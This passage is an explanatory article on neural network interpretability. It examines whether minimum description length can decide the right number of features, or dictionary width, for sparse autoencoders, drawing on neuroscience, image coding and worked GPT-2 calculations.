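# Description length and compression as criteria for what counts as a neural network feature

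## What is a network feature, and what is a description length?

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use the word "feature" for a unit of a network's representation or computation that can be studied by itself, such as the property "this text is in Arabic script". They break a network's internal activity into features so that they can understand it piece by piece. There are several methods for doing this, but no agreed test of which breakdown is right. One family of proposed tests is based on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Under these proposals, the right features are the ones that give the shortest description of what happens in the network.

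### Neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called the layer's activation at that position. In the MLP layers, which process each position separately, every entry of the vector is the output of one neuron.

Neurons look like the natural units, since the network comes already divided into them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic.)

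The usual explanation has been superposition: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and not its own neuron. The activation is then a weighted sum

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ says how strongly the feature is present. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a bit of the others.

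This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, i.e. when each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120° apart. If only one feature is present, at strength $t$, then reading the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is exact. If all three are present at equal strength, which hardly ever happens when features are sparse, their vectors cancel. The activation is then zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

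Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. If two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes and the pair is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues give another example. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and the data contain four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. A neuron that fires on one feature leaves a prediction loss of about 0.8, while a neuron that fires on two leaves about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on two features, even though there is no superposition.

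In late 2026, three papers directly challenged the case against neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In a companion study of a related model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but that it adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

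inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss across 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So it is unsettled how far a researcher can get with neurons alone. Going back to neurons would also leave open what counts as a unit, since Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as "one thing".

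### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of width

If superposition does hold, the feature directions are unknown and someone has to estimate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that researchers train to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

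$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own vector, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns of $W_d$ form the dictionary, and the number of columns, $D$, is its width. Researchers prefer to call each element of the dictionary a "latent" rather than a "feature" because it may not correspond to anything the network uses.

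Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers care about L0, the average number of latents active on one input position, but they use the sum instead because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length; otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latents small and the vectors long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

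The researcher picks $D$ before training starts, and nothing in this procedure determines it. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a single layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. These dictionaries give different decompositions of the same layer.

The disagreement follows a pattern called feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. In the 512-wide dictionary, one latent is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The 4,096-wide dictionary has three: one mostly for letters in base64 strings, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to plain text. The 16,384-wide dictionary has many more. One of the wider dictionaries has over a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context.

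How many base64 features does the layer have? Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealized set of features, and that a narrower dictionary gives a coarse summary of that set. If so, choosing the wrong width is not a very serious mistake. The base64 case gives the conjecture some support, because the third latent tracks a real distinction that nobody had looked for.

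But features can also split when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which artificial data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are two generating features by design. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a better combined score for error and sparsity than the best dictionary of two. The training loss can therefore favor a finer division whether or not the finer structure exists. The loss also does not penalize width, so a dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data set would have an L0 of 1 and no error, even though it explains nothing.

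The size of a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of the number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, wrote that even 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. Without a further criterion to fix the width, the choice remains a matter of convenience.

### Bits, codes and entropy

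The description length of an object is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit it using a given code. A bit is a binary digit, enough to answer one yes/no question. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the code, which is a rule for turning messages into strings of bits and back.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed somewhat, by an amount that can be calculated from Shannon's theory.

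An efficient code gives short code words to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the lopsided string a 0 has probability 0.8 and costs about 0.32 bits, while a 1 has probability 0.2 and costs about 2.32 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because one code word can cover a long block of digits.) The average cost per digit is

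$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) = 0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

so the 10,000 digits take about 7,200 bits. This average, $H$, is the Shannon entropy of the source, and no code that lets the receiver recover every digit can do better on average. Entropy is also the reason that sparse lists are cheap to send. If a latent is active at one position in a hundred, then saying whether it is on or off takes about 0.08 bits per position.

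Codes and probabilities are the same thing in two notations. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this using Kraft's inequality: in a code where no code word is the beginning of another, the lengths $\ell(x)$ must satisfy $\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$. Because this sum is limited, a short word for one message forces longer words on others, so choosing a code amounts to stating which messages you expect.

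### Two-part codes and the MDL principle

The receiver in the example above had to know the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 already. If not, the sender must transmit them too. A two-part code does this openly. The sender transmits a hypothesis $H$ about the data (the letter no longer stands for entropy here), then the data $D$ encoded with the help of that hypothesis, and the total is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

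The minimum description length (MDL) principle says to choose the hypothesis that makes this total smallest. Grünwald illustrates it with the problem of fitting a curve to $n$ scattered points. A straight line takes only two coefficients, but it misses most of the points, and the sender has to describe every error. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ goes through every point and leaves no errors to send, but its $n$ coefficients take about as many bits as the data. The total is smallest at some degree in between, perhaps three. MDL is thus a quantitative form of Occam's razor, in which extra complexity is justified only when it saves more bits than it adds.

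If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, the obvious choice for the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, but there is no obvious choice for $L(H)$. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure then risks becoming arbitrary. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, where the code for the weights amounts to a prior belief about which weights are likely.

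Kolmogorov complexity partly solves the problem of choosing a code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, however long the string. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and with modest amounts of data the constant may be large enough to change which description is shortest. Other codes avoid sending the model. In the prequential code, which Yang and colleagues use, sender and receiver each train the same model on the data sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. This removes $L(H)$, but the two parties must still agree on the model's design, starting point and training procedure. In practice, people always choose a restricted code based on what they know about the problem.

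MDL also does not assume that a true model exists. Grünwald counts this as an advantage, since the method has a clear meaning even when every candidate model is false. A researcher can therefore look for the shortest description of a network without assuming that the network has a definite list of features, but finding that description is not by itself evidence that such a list exists.

### Rate and distortion

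The description lengths so far were for exact transmission. Activations are lists of real numbers, and sending every decimal would take many bits for no benefit, so the description has to be lossy, as with a compressed photograph. The rate is the length of the compressed description in bits, and the distortion is the error that remains after decoding. Reducing the distortion requires a higher rate. For example, using one more bit for each number halves the step to which the sender rounds it. Each tolerated distortion has a lowest achievable rate, and no code can get below the curve that joins these points.

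A sparse autoencoder can be treated as a lossy compressor whose latents are the compressed message. But the shortest lossy description is defined only once we specify what kind of error we are measuring and how much of it is acceptable. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, allow error to be measured either as the difference between the original and rebuilt activations or as the damage to the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. These measures can rank dictionaries differently, because a large error in a direction that later layers ignore doesn't affect the predictions.

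### The proposal in two forms

In 2023, interpretability researchers were already trying out the idea of choosing features by description length. The idea comes in two forms, which differ in what the sender has to transmit.

In one form it is the activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latents for each activation, and the receiver rebuilds the activations to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Ayonrinde and colleagues write the cost as

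$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}.$$

The proposed features are the latents of the autoencoder with the smallest $DL$ among those that meet the tolerance. The decoder takes a fixed number of bits to describe, while the number needed for the latents grows with the amount of data, so on a large data set the latents account for nearly all of $DL$. A wider dictionary generally needs more bits to specify which latents are active, and the ordinary training loss does not count these bits. Under $DL$, a finer division into latents is preferred only if it makes the whole message shorter.

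In the other form, the sender transmits the computation that the network's weights perform to turn an input into an output. The candidate features are then pieces of the weights, and in a good decomposition, a few simple pieces are enough to reproduce the network's behavior on any given input.

There is no general reason to expect both forms to pick out the same units. Yang and colleagues describe a similar split in learning theory, where some researchers measure the compression of weights and others the compression of representations, and it is unclear whether these are the same property. They prove an inequality that connects the two measures, but it concerns how well networks generalize, not features. For features, suppose the text that a model reads has a regularity that shows up in the activations but that no later layer uses. If the tolerance is on activation error, the first form needs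 bits to describe that regularity, while a description of how the network computes its output can leave it out.

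## Where did the idea of features as the shortest description come from?

The idea of finding a network's units by looking for a short description is older than interpretability research. It began in neuroscience, and researchers used it in image processing before applying it to language models. Over time, they changed what they were trying to shorten, and most of the early versions could not have determined how many units there are.

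### Barlow and the cost of a nerve impulse

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relays between the sense organs and the higher brain are for. One answer he suggested was that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the unused share of a channel's capacity. If a message carries $H$ bits on average and lasts $T$ seconds, and the channel could carry $C$ bits per second, the redundancy is $1 - H/(CT)$. A relay can reduce it by packing the same information into a channel with less capacity.

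In Barlow's simplified model, a nerve fiber either fires or doesn't fire in each short interval, and the relay can vary only the average number of impulses. Reducing redundancy then means using fewer impulses on average, so the relay represents common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with many.

Barlow considered a relay with two input fibers, A and B, and two output fibers, X and Y. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are 24 reversible codes. Suppose that A and B both fire rarely, and that B almost never fires without A. To keep output firing low, the code represents the most common input, silence, by silence, and the rarest input, B alone, by X and Y firing together. That leaves two codes, and in both of them one output fiber fires exactly when A and B differ. Few people would have listed "A and B differ" as a natural feature of this input, so the units of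 an economical code need not be the ones a person would choose.

Later work replaced the count of impulses with entropy. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow and colleagues (1989) proved that increasing the output channel's capacity can lower the entropy of the code. This is an early hint of why a dictionary wider than the activation space might give a shorter description.

Barlow eventually decided that the original hypothesis had overemphasized compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) gave an anatomical reason. The two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibers, but the first visual area of the cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. If capacity grows that much, redundancy must increase, because the cortex cannot create information about the stimulus.

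The other reason matters more for neural network features. In a tightly compressed code, many neurons are typically active at once, and each takes part in many different messages. Twenty on/off units can distinguish a million inputs, but then no unit stands for any particular input, and it is hard to count how often that input occurs. In a simple model, reliably counting $R$ different inputs took about $R$ units, not the $\log_2 R$ that are enough to distinguish them. Barlow concluded that coding should make hidden regularities explicit instead of removing them. So a short code does not by itself give units that can be interpreted one at a time. Getting such units requires restricting the code in advance, usually by making it sparse.

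### Sparse codes for natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried this restriction on photographs. They wrote each small image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns,

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

and wanted the coefficients $a_i$ to be as independent of one another as possible. The entropy of all the coefficients together is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, and the two are equal only if the coefficients are independent. So if the code preserves the information in the image, a way to remove dependence is to lower the separate entropies. Olshausen and Field guessed that a few patterns out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. They therefore looked for low-entropy codes in which each coefficient is usually close to zero, by minimizing

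$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i/\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function that makes it expensive to spread activity over many coefficients. One of the functions they tried was $S(x) = |x|$, which gives the same kind of penalty as the sparse autoencoder loss. In this work, then, sparsity was a means of getting low entropy.

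They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs. Most of the patterns became small, oriented, edge-like shapes at various scales, similar to what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Training reduced the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to this experiment.

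But Olshausen and Field set the number of patterns to 192 before training, and their cost function has no term for describing the patterns themselves. It measures only the description length of the data given a dictionary of patterns that the receiver already has, so it doesn't penalize adding more patterns.

### Charging for the dictionary

An early link between autoencoders and description length came from Hinton and Zemel, who in 1993 used a bound on description length to train an autoencoder's weights. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, then used description length to choose the size of a dictionary. Their complaint will sound familiar: people were setting the size and the sparsity by hand, or by checking which values worked best in some application. They proposed to minimize the length of a message in three parts,

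$$L = L(\text{errors} \mid \text{coefficients, dictionary}) + L(\text{coefficients} \mid \text{dictionary}) + L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The sender encodes the errors at the same precision as the pixels, so the receiver recovers the image exactly and nobody has to choose a tolerance. Suppose that $k$ of the $p$ dictionary vectors are active in one patch. To describe the coefficients, the sender uses $\log_2 p$ bits to give $k$, $\log_2\binom{p}{k}$ bits to specify which $k$ vectors are active, one bit for each sign, and some more for the magnitudes. In one typical run, specifying which vectors were active took more bits than specifying the values of their coefficients.

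With $n$ patches of $m$ pixels each, describing each dictionary vector takes about $\frac{m}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, plus an amount that depends on how smooth the vector is. For patches of 8 by 8 pixels and $n = 10{,}000$, the first part is about 425 bits. A new vector is worth adding only if it saves more bits across all the patches than it takes to describe. One of their algorithms starts with an empty dictionary and adds vectors until the total message length stops falling. Another starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used vectors as long as this shortens the message.

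On the standard test image "Boats", the pruning algorithm ended with 170 vectors and 5.13 bits per pixel, compared with 8 for the raw image. The growing algorithm stopped at 34 vectors and 5.19 bits. A faster variant of it stopped at 20 vectors and 5.22 bits.

The dictionary with the shortest message has 170 vectors. But the largest dictionary has more than eight times as many vectors as the smallest, and its message is less than 2% shorter. All three searches can get stuck in local optima, so even 170 may not be the best size. Differences this small could also depend on details of the code, such as the rule for predicting each pixel of a dictionary vector from its neighbors. Any of the three dictionaries will do for compressing an image, but the uncertainty about size matters a lot if the size is supposed to count something real. Ramírez and Sapiro did not claim that it does, and they treated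 their probability models as tools, not as statements about the true nature of the data.

### Features as the simplest factorization

The stronger claim appeared in "Features as the Simplest Factorization", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Bricken, Batson, Olah and others began by admitting that they did not really know what a feature is, although their research depended on the concept. They also had to choose a dictionary width that would capture all the features without splitting a true one into several parts.

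They wondered whether a single definition could solve both problems: features are "the simplest factorization of the activations". Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and factorize it as

$$A = SD,$$

where $S$ is the sparse code, with one row for each activation, and $D$ is the dictionary (the matrix itself here, not its width). If the simplest factorization exists and is unique, the rows of $D$ are the features and the number of rows is the number of features.

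To measure simplicity, the Anthropic team used a quantity that they called "total information". They sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins. The surprisal of an entry is $-\log_2$ of the share of entries that fall in the same bin, which is the ideal code length from Shannon's theory. The total information is the sum over both matrices:

$$I(S,D) = -\sum_{i,j}\log_2 p_S(S_{ij}) \;-\; \sum_{j,k}\log_2 p_D(D_{jk}).$$

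Suppose that 99% of the entries of $S$ fall in the bin around zero. Each of these takes about 0.014 bits to encode, while every other entry takes at least 6.6 bits, so a sparser $S$ takes fewer bits. A larger dictionary adds entries to $D$, few of which are zero, and also adds columns to $S$. The hope was that the bits saved by sparsity and the bits added by a larger dictionary would balance at the right dictionary size.

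The measure is cruder than the one Ramírez and Sapiro used. It codes every entry separately, so it misses any pattern in which latents occur together. The team set the top of the histogram at the largest matrix entry from any experiment, so one run with an extreme value can change the totals for all the others. They expected to revise the formula, and they asked readers to treat everything in the update like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

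### The bounce

The team tested the measure on artificial data. They generated sparse vectors with known numbers of dimensions and non-zero entries, and projected them at random into 32 dimensions. They then tried to recover the original sparse structure from the projections, using a learning method that alternated between finding sparse coefficients for a fixed dictionary and refitting the dictionary to those coefficients. They repeated this for many dictionary sizes and strengths of the sparsity penalty, and plotted each solution's mean squared error against its total information.

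This is a rate–distortion plot, with total information as the rate. As the dictionary grew, the solutions improved until its size matched the true number of factors, and then they "bounced". The solutions with the correct size were on the Pareto frontier, so no other solution had both lower error and less information. They also scored best on a separate test comparing the learned vectors with the true ones. On these data, total information therefore identified the right dictionary without using the true vectors, which the separate test requires.

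Anthropic's note suggested that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The argument is roughly that the ordinary training loss gives no reason to stop widening a dictionary, whereas description length does if the activations really are sums of a fixed set of $K$ directions. With fewer than $K$ vectors, some directions have no vector of their own, which increases the error or the number of active entries. Vectors beyond $K$ add bits to the description without capturing anything new. The curve of description length against dictionary size should therefore turn sharply at $K$ for a wide range of error levels.

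The sharpness of the minimum matters because any code that counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary will have some minimum. Whatever the data look like, further vectors will eventually add more bits than they save. The "Boats" image has such a minimum, but it is so shallow that 20 vectors give nearly as short a description as 170. Another check is to add more data. If there are $K$ directions, the minimum should stay at $K$, whereas if there is no fixed set, it should move to a larger dictionary, because the bits used to describe each vector are spread over more activations.

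### Why synthetic data is a weak test

The artificial data were sums of a few directions from a fixed list, as dictionary learning assumes. The experiment shows that total information can find the right number when there is one, but not what happens when there isn't, which is the case that matters for deciding whether a network has a definite list of features. A more demanding test would include data with no correct number and check that no bounce appears. Olshausen and Field tested their method in the same limited way, on images built from known pixels, gratings or edge-like patches, which it recovered.

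Real activations may differ from the artificial ones in ways that make the bounce less clear or remove it. The same update raises the concern that correlated features may be harder to separate. It also includes a toy model by Olah and Batson in which the features lie along a continuous curve, motivated by the curve detectors of an image model, where about ten neurons each respond to a range of orientations. Because orientation is continuous, a dictionary could just as well divide the circle into eight parts or thirty. Minimizing description length would still select a number, but that number would reflect the error tolerance and the bits needed to describe each vector, rather than how many orientations exist.

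Bricken and colleagues later worried that iterative dictionary learning of this kind might be "too strong", because it could recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access. They switched to sparse autoencoders partly for this reason. A bounce found by the stronger method could therefore reflect structure in the activations that the network doesn't use.

### Has anyone found a bounce in a language model?

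The main follow-up studies do not report one. In October 2023, five months after the note, Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries for a one-layer language model. They had first looked for an information-based measure of quality, but wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory" as a single number to guide the work. By then they also had less need to find the right number of features, because they conjectured that narrow dictionaries summarize wide ones, in which case a researcher can learn something from either.

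Ayonrinde and colleagues, who cite both the May 2023 note and Ramírez and Sapiro, found what they call "a similar bounce" in description length, but for images of handwritten digits rather than language model activations. Fel and colleagues used activations from a large network, the vision model DINOv3. They grouped dictionary vectors into blocks that switch on together, and the description was shortest with two to four vectors per block. This minimum is over block size, not the number of blocks, and it moved toward smaller blocks as the dictionary got wider.

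## How does description length trade sparsity against dictionary size?

A wider dictionary shortens the total description only if it lowers L0 enough to offset the extra bits needed to specify which latents are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off that is simple enough to check by hand. However, it omits the bits needed to describe the decoder, so the dictionary it rates best is one that memorizes the data.

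### Sender, receiver and tolerance

In the protocol Ayonrinde and colleagues describe, the sender transmits the decoder once, and then the rounded latents for every activation. The receiver doesn't need the encoder, so its size doesn't count toward the description length.

To find the shortest description within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a researcher trains several autoencoders of different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance. The researcher then rounds each autoencoder's latents more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. The coarsest acceptable rounding determines $B$, the number of bits for each active value. Finally, the researcher calculates the length of each description and picks the shortest. The search covers only trained autoencoders, so it can miss a shorter description.

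### Why add up the latents separately?

The shortest message that meets the tolerance may be impossible for a person to read, which was Barlow's worry about compact codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. Write $z$ as a sum of parts $z_i$, where each part keeps one latent and sets the others to zero. An explanation $e$ is independently additive if

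$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

so that understanding the latents one at a time is enough to understand them together. Without this property a reader would have to study combinations, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs alone.

A linear decoder meets the requirement because each active latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction, regardless of the other latents. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one latent could then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one kind of dependence, in which latents form trees and a child can be active only when its parent is, but a reader can still understand each tree separately.

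They also use independent additivity to fix how to measure the message. Its length is the sum of the lengths for the separate latents, and the ideal length for one latent is its entropy:

$$DL = \sum_i H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_{\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha,$$

where $p^i_\alpha$ is the share of token positions at which latent $i$ has the rounded value $\alpha$. A latent that is only ever on or off takes at most one bit per position. One that takes many different values needs more, and one that never fires needs none.

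The sender compresses each latent's values as if the other latents didn't exist. Additivity of the explanations doesn't strictly require this. If one latent responds to Paris and another to France, and they often fire together, a code that exploits this would be shorter than the sum of the two entropies, and the decoder could remain linear. Adding up the separate entropies is therefore a further choice. It lengthens the description whenever latents depend on each other, so it favors dictionaries with independent latents. For trees, Ayonrinde and colleagues relax this rule by using the child's entropy given that its parent is active.

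### The bits for one active latent

Calculating entropies requires the distribution of every latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a rougher formula that needs only three numbers. For each active latent, the sender transmits an index, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits because there are $D$ possibilities, and a value, which takes $B$ bits. With $L_0$ active latents on average,

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

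The sender needs a few more bits to mark where each list ends, which the formula ignores.

The formula is an upper bound on the sum of entropies for any ordinary dictionary. If latent $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, its entropy is at most $h(p_i) + p_i B$, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the cost of saying whether it is on or off. For a given $L_0$, the total is largest when all latents are active equally often, with $p_i = L_0/D$. This gives

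$$\sum_i H(p_i) \;\le\; L_0 B + D\,h(L_0/D) \;\le\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 D - \log_2 L_0 + 1.44).$$

The right-hand side is smaller than $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ when $L_0$ exceeds about 2.7. In practice, some latents fire far more often than others, which lowers the entropies further.

### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released them with a model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, which gives their width as 32 times the 768 dimensions of the model's activations. That makes 24,576 latents, or roughly 25,000. The dictionary for layer 8 has an L0 of 65. Latents are never negative, so an 8-bit number can do without its sign, and $B = 7$. The message for one token then takes

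$$65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000) = 65 \times (7 + 14.61) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits}.$$

About two thirds of these bits say which latents are active, and only one third say how strongly.

The alternative is to skip the autoencoder and send the 768 numbers of the raw activation, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. (Raw activations can be negative, so strictly each number also needs a sign bit, which brings the total to 6,144.) By these figures, the sparse description is almost four times shorter.

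But the two descriptions differ in error. The autoencoder accounts for 93% of the variance of the activations, while the raw numbers are nearly exact, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. A standard result from rate–distortion theory is that, for a given variance and error, a Gaussian takes the most bits to describe. Describing a Gaussian with 7% of its variance left unexplained takes $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits per number, so an ideal code for the raw activation would need at most about 1,470 bits to match the autoencoder's error. Such a code need not satisfy independent additivity, and practical codes need slightly more bits than ideal ones. Still, most of the gap between 5,376 and 1,405 comes from the difference in error. The example is therefore better evidence about how to choose among sparse dictionaries than about whether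 they compress well.

### What a wider dictionary has to achieve

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every index. In the GPT-2 example that is 65 extra bits per token, unless L0 falls. The two descriptions have equal length when

$$L_0 = \frac{1{,}405}{7 + 14.61 + 1} \approx 62.1,$$

so doubling the width shortens the message only if the wider dictionary can reach the same error with fewer than about 62.1 active latents. This is a reduction of 4.4%. The training loss has no such threshold, and any reduction in L0 counts as an improvement.

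The threshold depends on the code, and the simple formula uses a wasteful one. It treats the active latents as an ordered list, although their order doesn't affect the reconstruction. The same 65 latents can be ordered in $65!$ ways, so the list wastes $\log_2 65! \approx 302$ bits. The code that Ramírez and Sapiro used for image patches avoids this by sending the number of active latents and then specifying the set. For the GPT-2 dictionary, the number takes about 15 bits and the set about 648, compared with 950 for the list. This reduces the total from 1,405 to about 1,117 bits.

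With the unordered code, doubling the width is worthwhile only if L0 falls below about 61.1, a reduction of 6%. Changing the code therefore moves the threshold slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied dictionaries scores better.

### How much does L0 fall in practice?

Usually it falls by much more than 6%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of many widths on activations from GPT-4, with exactly $k$ latents active on every token. They warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary lets more information through for the same $k$. Description length puts a number on that extra information. Their fitted law for the error is

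$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,D^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The left part shrinks as the dictionary widens, and the right part depends only on $k$.

Under this law, if a dictionary of 131,072 latents reaches a given error with 64 active, one twice as wide reaches the same error with about 44. At 7 bits per value, the description shrinks from 1,536 bits to about 1,100. Any number of active latents below 61.4 would have shortened it. More doublings shorten the description further. At 16 million latents, the width of the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, the law gives about 11 active latents and 350 bits.

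The formula $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ has a minimum along this curve, but at a dictionary size far larger than anyone has trained. If the law held indefinitely, the minimum would come at fewer than two active latents per token and more than $10^{16}$ latents in the dictionary. The law isn't reliable that far out, but the index bits alone clearly do little to limit dictionary size.

A wider dictionary with fewer active latents can have both a lower reconstruction error and a shorter description. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports errors for public dictionaries with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 4,096 latents with 40 active has an error of 2.405, while one of 16,384 with 20 active has an error of 2.350. At 7 bits per value, their descriptions take 760 and 420 bits, respectively.

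The result is different for the smaller model Pythia-160m, where the narrowest dictionary gives the shortest description at low error. With 320 latents active, the error is 0.0054 for the narrowest dictionary, 0.0052 for the middle one and 0.0051 for the widest. To make up for its longer indices, the middle dictionary would have to match the narrowest one's error with about 290 active latents, but interpolating between the measurements suggests that it needs about 310. Many latents in the wider dictionaries never fire, so the formula overstates the description length for those dictionaries, but counting only the live latents doesn't reverse the result.

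In the same layer of the same model, the widest dictionary is better when the tolerance is looser. With 20 active latents, it has an error of 2.35 and a description length of 460 bits, while the narrowest, with 40 active latents, has an error of 2.50 and a description length of 760 bits. When a reader of the forum version of their paper asked whether the rate–distortion curves of different autoencoders cross, Ayonrinde and colleagues said they expected something of the kind but had not tested it rigorously. These measurements suggest that the curves do cross. If so, the best dictionary width for a layer depends on how much error is acceptable.

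The benefit of a wider dictionary also varies by layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering every layer of two language models. Widening the dictionary reduced the error more slowly in the middle and final layers, where the activations lie on more strongly curved surfaces. At the six layers with enough different widths to estimate a floor, the error also appeared to approach one that extra latents could not lower. Near such a floor, a wider dictionary cannot reduce L0 much, so its longer indices only lengthen the message. However, training budgets differed between widths, and a floor fitted to a few widths is a rough estimate.

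### The one-hot extreme

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the GPT-2 example to argue that description length also rules out an extremely wide dictionary. They consider a one-hot code, which has a separate dictionary vector for every activation, so exactly one latent is active on each token. They set $D$ to the number of possible 128-token sequences from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, ten times that of the ordinary dictionary.

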